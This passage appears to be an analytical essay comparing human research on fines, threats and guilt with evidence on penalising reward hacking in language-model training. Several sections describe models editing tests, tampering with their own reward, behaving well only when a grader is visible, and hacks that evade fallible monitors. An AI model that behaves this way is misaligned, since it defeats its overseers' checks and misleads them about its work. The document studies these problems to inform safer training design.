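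Turner limited his essay to policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO, that learn directly from reward without a learned model of how the environment will respond. He said he hadn't analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model, and critics have focused on this gap. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on text about graders, rewards and reward hacking. Reasoning about what the grader will reward can therefore appear in its early attempts, and reinforcement learning can strengthen it. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

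Some critics go further and say that reward hacking itself shows that models pursue reward. Turner disagrees because a model can find an unintended way to do a task, such as hard-coding the answers to a test, without pursuing the score. Notes in which a model mentions getting a higher score are also weak evidence, since the model may only be repeating how people write about AI or using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

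The best evidence for the critics is Anthropic's model from August 2026, which tampered with its own reward and behaved well when no grader was visible. It shows that reinforcement learning can produce something close to a reward-seeker, but not how often this happens in training that developers have tried to keep free of loopholes.

The two views make the same prediction while the penalty is in force, because Becker's formula describes which behaviour training strengthens whether or not the model has any concept of the penalty. The predictions differ after training. Suppose a monitor caught 90% of edited tests in training and nobody runs it after release. If reward only reinforces behaviour, the released model edits tests about as rarely as it did at the end of training. If the model has learned to pursue reward, it edits tests wherever the prompt suggests that nobody checks. Only the second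 model should respond to a prompt that changes how likely checking seems, the equivalent of a tax office letter that changes only the perceived chance of an audit.

### What a penalty communicates

Most people in the earlier studies took a penalty as a message from whoever imposed it. Parents in Haifa may have inferred from the notice that the owner was mild, and an investor in Bonn who threatened a fine while asking for the larger share came across as greedy. Psychologists have asked whether people normally interpret punishment this way.

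Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, give the example of a two-year-old who gets candy for using the toilet. He might conclude that using the toilet is right, or that it is a good way to get candy. A parent who rewards him must assume he is one kind of learner or the other, and the two need different teaching.

The researchers tested which kind of learner people imagine by using a task in which only a learner who maximizes reward would go wrong. Suppose a dog called Fido should walk three steps along a garden path and into the house, and his owner gives him a biscuit for each correct step. If Fido takes a biscuit as a sign that he did the right thing, he goes indoors after three biscuits. If he only wants biscuits, he does better to step forward and back repeatedly, which earns a biscuit every second step for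 as long as his owner keeps rewarding the forward steps. Any sequence of actions that returns to its starting point with a net gain is called a positive reward cycle. The owner can remove the cycle by rewarding Fido only when he enters the house, or by punishing each step back enough to cancel the biscuit.

People who thought of learners as reward-maximizers would avoid such cycles or remove them. In three sets of experiments, participants trained virtual dogs, first by judging single actions, then by teaching a dog programmed to improve, and finally by teaching real learning algorithms. Ho and colleagues report that participants had a strong bias towards using rewards and punishments as signals. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) had already questioned the usual assumption that such feedback works through ordinary reward learning.

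People also expect others to read punishment in this way. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one as long as it conveys the message. This fits the tiny Swiss voting fine, which seems to have kept turnout up.

A policy-gradient algorithm learns from a numerical reward that doesn't indicate who lowered it or why. Human findings that depend on how people interpret the punisher should therefore not carry over to training. The Haifa effect, in which a small fine made parents late more often, does not seem to carry over, since even the smallest deduction in Countdown-Code made cheating rarer.

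Like other people, developers may well design rewards as messages and create cycles without noticing. For example, a developer might give a coding agent 0.2 points each time a failing test starts to pass during a session. The developer means this as encouragement, but the agent can collect another 0.2 points each time it breaks a test and repairs it. Deducting at least as much whenever a passing test starts to fail would prevent the agent from gaining points this way.

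The prompt is the obvious place for a developer to give a model a reason. Anthropic's inoculation prompts show that a sentence there can change what a model learns in training, because giving permission to hack reduced the wider misconduct that followed. Hoffman's account of discipline suggests the opposite approach, explaining why an edited test harms the person who relies on it. Research on models has not yet combined such an explanation with a reward deduction. If the monitor misses many hacks, the explanation might do harm, as an explicit ban might.

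### Motives that a penalty could weaken

A penalty can crowd out a motive only if the motive already exists. Qwen3-4B almost never hacked before the loophole training, so pretrained models have at least a tendency not to cheat. This tendency may come from something like a norm, or it may only reflect how few programs in the training text overwrite their own tests. The Haifa fine may have led parents to see late pickup as a service they were paying for rather than a favour from the teachers. A deduction can't have that effect on the model in either case, because the model never reads it.

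If crowding out happened during training, a model would hack more under a small penalty than under none. None of the experiments with deductions found this. Wu and Tang's weaker penalty had little effect, but Phi-4-mini still hacked less often with it than with no penalty. When training does weaken a model's honest tendencies, the cause seems to be the reward for successful hacks, not the penalty for caught ones.

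Insufficient justification is harder to test in model training. In the forbidden-toy sessions, the adults never had to carry out a threat, because nearly every child obeyed. A deduction affects training only when it is applied, so if a model never edits a test, deductions of 1 and 100 leave the same parameters. Deductions alone therefore can't reproduce the original experiment. A closer copy would put a mild warning in one group's training prompts and a severe one in another's, make sure both groups stopped hacking, and then remove the warnings.

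Where deductions did apply in Countdown-Code, larger ones reduced hacking more, which points the opposite way from the toy experiments. But the researchers didn't continue training after switching the deductions off, so the result is only weak evidence about which size would have the more lasting effect.

Something like self-perception appears in Anthropic's work, where rewarding forbidden hacks seemed to change the model's character as well as its habits. Bem's child notices what she did and draws a conclusion about herself, whereas a training update may link the act to the model's character directly, without the model considering its own conduct. If so, how the act is described matters a great deal and the size of the penalty matters much less, whereas the results of the toy experiments with children depended on the size of the threat.

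### Guilt when nobody is looking

Steven Byrnes studies how one might build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns the way brains do. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he uses a thought experiment to explain why most people don't exploit others whenever they can do so without being seen.

In one thought experiment, a supernatural being offers a man a button. On the first day, pressing it would put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and protect 100,000 people from HIV. The offers get worse, and by the tenth day the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. Nobody would ever know. He would press the button on the first day and refuse on the tenth, because thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself, as immediately as stubbing a toe.

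Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent visibly does and what happens in the world. Under such a function, an agent receives no penalty for breaking a rule without being caught. Because this repeatedly leads to reward, training teaches the agent to do it. Human compassion and guilt depend partly on what a person is thinking, so they act as a penalty whether or not anybody sees the offence.

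When guilt is added to Becker's calculation, it can deter a person even if the expected fine is too small to do so. Suppose an offence gains 10, the chance of detection is 5%, the fine is 60 and guilt is equivalent to a loss of 8. The expected fine is 3, so a person who would feel the guilt loses 1 by offending and refrains. A learner without guilt gains 7. The same fine would deter that learner only if the chance of detection were above one in six.

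Byrnes also doubts that training would naturally arrive at the better rule. He expects a learner to pick up "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because the first rule connects directly to the other person's annoyance. Both rules require some idea of what the other person believes, so the better one may not be simpler to learn.

Byrnes hypothesizes that guilt and compassion last because people learn what counts as another person's distress mostly when others are physically present, and this part of learning pauses when they are absent. Someone who thinks of a distant sufferer still has the reaction, but the lack of consequences doesn't weaken it. His hypothesis is about the brain, and the machine he worries about doesn't exist yet, so his argument applies only partly to today's language models.

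A commenter on his post objected that he attributes too much to instinct. The commenter argued that for most of history people lived alongside slaves and watched them suffer without much objection, so a good deal of present-day compassion must come from culture and argument. Language models learn from the same culture, and the commenter thinks this already lets Claude reason sensibly about strange moral cases. If so, a model could have some equivalent of a conscience before any developer penalises it, and developers would need to ask whether a penalty damages that conscience.

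Children obey partly to please their parents. The peeking experiment at McGill suggested this, since children were more truthful after an appeal to the adult's happiness. By contrast, a reward deduction doesn't come from a person whose approval the model could lose. Training on people's ratings does reward approval, but in the medical chat environment it led the model to agree with patients who were wrong.

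Friends, employers and courts also constrain people. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems remain outside such norms and institutions. *Alignment is social*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes the basic alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act for the good of others. Nagin thought arrest deters people largely because they can lose jobs and friends over it, but a model penalized in training has neither to lose.

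### An agent that learns its caregiver's rewards

Few researchers have tried to build the missing source of reward, one that remains when the observer leaves. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated a simple version with rewards instead of penalties.

Their agent moves around a five-by-five grid that contains a green square and three obstacles. It loses 0.045 points for each step forward, and a simulated caregiver gives it 0.4 points for reaching the green square. If the square is four steps away, the agent gains 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 points from the trip, ignoring a small discount for delay. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves, and the agent loses 0.18 points on the same trip but nothing by turning on the spot. The agent had learned to reach the square, but it soon stopped going there.

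The researchers then gave another agent a second neural network, trained on the rewards it had received from the caregiver. This internal reward model learned to predict how much the caregiver would give for any action in any situation. The agent's total reward was

*U* = *R*<sub>e</sub> + *P* · *R*<sub>s</sub> + (1 − *P*) · *R*<sub>i</sub>,

where *R*<sub>e</sub> is the cost of moving, *R*<sub>s</sub> the caregiver's reward, *R*<sub>i</sub> the internal model's prediction of it, and *P* is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. With this addition, the agent kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

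The internal rewards also worked in a modestly different setting. The researchers trained agents on grids with one obstacle, then removed the caregiver and let them continue learning on grids with five obstacles using only internal rewards. These agents did significantly better than copies whose learning had stopped, and not significantly worse than agents that still received the caregiver's real rewards. In another version, the caregiver rewarded an agent for clearing a boulder out of another player's way, and the researchers report that the agent internalized this helpful behaviour as well.

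The internal model has to be accurate, though. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the model on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, while the number of squares it reached fell. Incomplete internalization had led to another form of reward hacking, in which the agent moved in loops that the faulty model scored highly.

The simulation shows that a learned copy of somebody's judgments can sustain behaviour without them, but the designers had to supply the copy and the rule for switching to it. Nothing similar happens automatically when a developer deducts reward from a language model. A model with fixed parameters also doesn't need such a copy to stay as it is. An internal reward model would matter most for a system that keeps learning after release, where the monitor might be absent and hacks might still earn reward. If that reward model copied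 the monitor, it would also have the monitor's blind spots.

### Detection without an observer in mind

People who conceal an offence usually have some idea of what the observer can see. Three-year-olds often misjudge this, and the pupils at the harsh West African school judged it better than most. Concealment in models can start by chance, without any such idea or any intention to deceive, because training samples thousands of attempts and strengthens those that happen to escape the monitor.

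This may make models more likely than people to switch to another kind of misconduct when one kind is penalised. When police increased patrols at crime hot spots, offenders mostly didn't move to the next street, because their habits and homes tied them to an area and many offences depended on a particular place. A model in training has little to keep it to one kind of hack if another earns more reward, and in the experiments with realistic monitors, most runs still ended in hacking.

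### The dispute over the human analogy

Some alignment researchers think these comparisons should go much deeper. Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that people are the only known example of general intelligences that come to care about one another, and that researchers had neglected this example. Evolution explains why kind people exist, but not how a particular child comes to care about her sister. That process must happen within the child's lifetime, so researchers might be able to find it and build something similar.

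Critics replied that researchers had considered this and concluded that the mechanisms wouldn't carry over to AI. People have roughly equal power, which gives them reasons to cooperate with each other, but they often treat animals badly. Evolution gave children instincts that make them teachable, including a need for their parents' love, and nobody has given an AI system these instincts. People also tamper with their own feelings, for instance with drugs, and a capable AI system could find this kind of tampering much easier.

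Defenders of the essay pointed out that loving parents and vegans care about beings with far less power than they have. They also compared the search for mechanisms to flight. No bird can lift a ton, but the principles that keep a bird in the air also work for aircraft, which people could build without evolving them.

A list of differences between people and models can't settle whether a finding about penalties transfers, because a difference may be irrelevant to the mechanism behind the finding. But most of the mechanisms proposed in the earlier studies are guesses. Gneezy and Rustichini couldn't say which of two accounts explained why more parents came late after daycares in Haifa introduced a fine, so nobody can say with confidence what the equivalent of that situation would be for a model.

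Children also learn by imitation, which arguments about punishment tend to overlook. A child who sees her father slow down only for speed cameras learns to do the same, and fines for speeding will not easily undo that. The point applies fairly well to trained models. In Countdown-Code, cleaning up the worked examples that the model imitated was more effective than any reward deduction.

In 2026 Agarwal and colleagues drew a different lesson from human societies, treating alignment as a problem of incentives and correction in which the designer sets rewards so that good conduct is the stable outcome of a game. One of them has compared this to markets, which get useful work out of strangers without inspecting their character, though markets also need rules. A reader objected that the scheme requires a reliable, if expensive, way to establish whether an answer was good. Developers also want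 good behaviour where they have no such check, and there they need to know what the model learned. The three tests for an internalized norm address that question, so deterrence theory can't replace them.

### Harsher penalties and fewer inspections

In the game between a solver and an auditor, auditing takes resources, so an auditor that responds to incentives audits only if it expects to catch enough cheating to justify using them. The usual advice on deterrence leaves this out.

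In the simplest version by Agarwal and colleagues, Ω is again the solver's gain from misbehaving, and *r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub> is what a bad verdict costs it. The auditor earns *r*<sub>catch</sub> for catching misconduct, loses *r*<sub>fp</sub> for auditing an honest answer, and pays *r*<sub>audit</sub> for every audit. Each side is indifferent between its options when

*p*<sub>audit</sub> = Ω / (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub>) and *p*<sub>align</sub> = (*r*<sub>catch</sub> − *r*<sub>audit</sub>) / (*r*<sub>catch</sub> + *r*<sub>fp</sub>),

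where *p*<sub>audit</sub> is the share of answers audited and *p*<sub>align</sub> the share that are honest.

The solver's penalty appears only in the first equation. Suppose Ω is 1 and the auditor's three numbers are 5 for a catch, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an audit. If the gap is 2, the auditor checks half of all answers, and half of all answers are honest. If the developer makes the penalty much harsher, so that the gap is 10, the auditor checks only a tenth of the answers, but half of all answers are still honest. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 5 to 20 would increase the honest share to about 83%.

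The game may not reach the balance these numbers describe. If every answer is honest, audits only cost money, so the auditor stops. The solver then benefits from misbehaving and starts again, which gives the auditor something to catch. Agarwal and colleagues found no stable balance under ordinary conditions, and concluded that the rewards should change during training to keep the solver and auditor near honest answers with few audits.

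In one experiment, a controller chose among eight sets of rewards, and the share of answers that were confidently wrong fell from 62% to 29%. With fixed rewards, it stayed at about 60%. On an unfamiliar benchmark, the share was 57% with the controller and 84% with a simple fixed reward, but the model trained with the controller solved fewer problems because it declined to answer more of them. Each method had a single training run. The results support changing rewards over time, but the experiment didn't test whether raising the penalty alone would reduce audits.

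The argument also applies only where inspection responds to incentives. A program that checks every attempt keeps doing so when hacks become rare. A company might check less if a team that rarely flags anything loses its budget, though that is a guess. People in experiments often behave better than the theory predicts. Players in Zurich, for example, paid to punish free riders without getting anything back. An auditor trained only on its own reward lacks the indignation behind such punishment, so this may be a rare case in which an economic model fits machines better than people.

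### The findings compared

The table compares the main human findings with the evidence from models. "Carries over" means that trained models show a similar result, even if the cause differs.

| Finding in people | Prediction for trained models | Evidence so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small fine made Haifa parents later | A small deduction increases hacking | Even the smallest deduction in Countdown-Code cut cheating, though some models complied less after reading about a small fine | Fails in training, may hold for prompts |
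| Children resisted a toy for longer after a mild threat than after a severe one | A small deduction has a more lasting effect than a large one | Larger deductions cut hacking further during training, and nobody compared them after removal | Untested |
| Pupils at a harsh school lied more skilfully | A penalty with a fallible monitor favours hacks that the monitor misses | Most runs with realistic monitors and simple penalties ended in hacking, and OpenAI found that penalising visible intent could hide it | Carries over, without any need for intent |
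| Zurich players cooperated less once punishment ended | Hacking returns if training continues without the deduction | Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated agent lost a habit when its rewards stopped | Untested in language models |
| Danes were honest about income that others reported | A model behaves well mainly in the settings where training checked it | Anthropic's chat training removed misconduct in chats but left up to 70% of it in agentic tests | Carries over |
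| Certain punishment usually deterred more than severe punishment | Frequent small fines work better than rare large ones | Wang and colleagues found a gain of about 4 points in small models | Carries over, on thin evidence |
| Punishing cooperators weakened cooperation | False alarms make honest work less rewarding | Penalties from fallible monitors cost more programming ability than discarding flagged answers did | Carries over |
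| Children whose mothers explained rules did better on measures of conscience | A penalty with a stated reason generalises better | Permission in the prompt changed what hacking taught, but nobody combined a reason with a deduction | Untested |
| Guilt restrains people when nobody is watching | A deduction alone creates no cost for undetected hacks | Anthropic's reward-seeking model misbehaved for graders, and the simulated agent needed a built-in internal reward | Fails, unless designers or pretraining supply a substitute |
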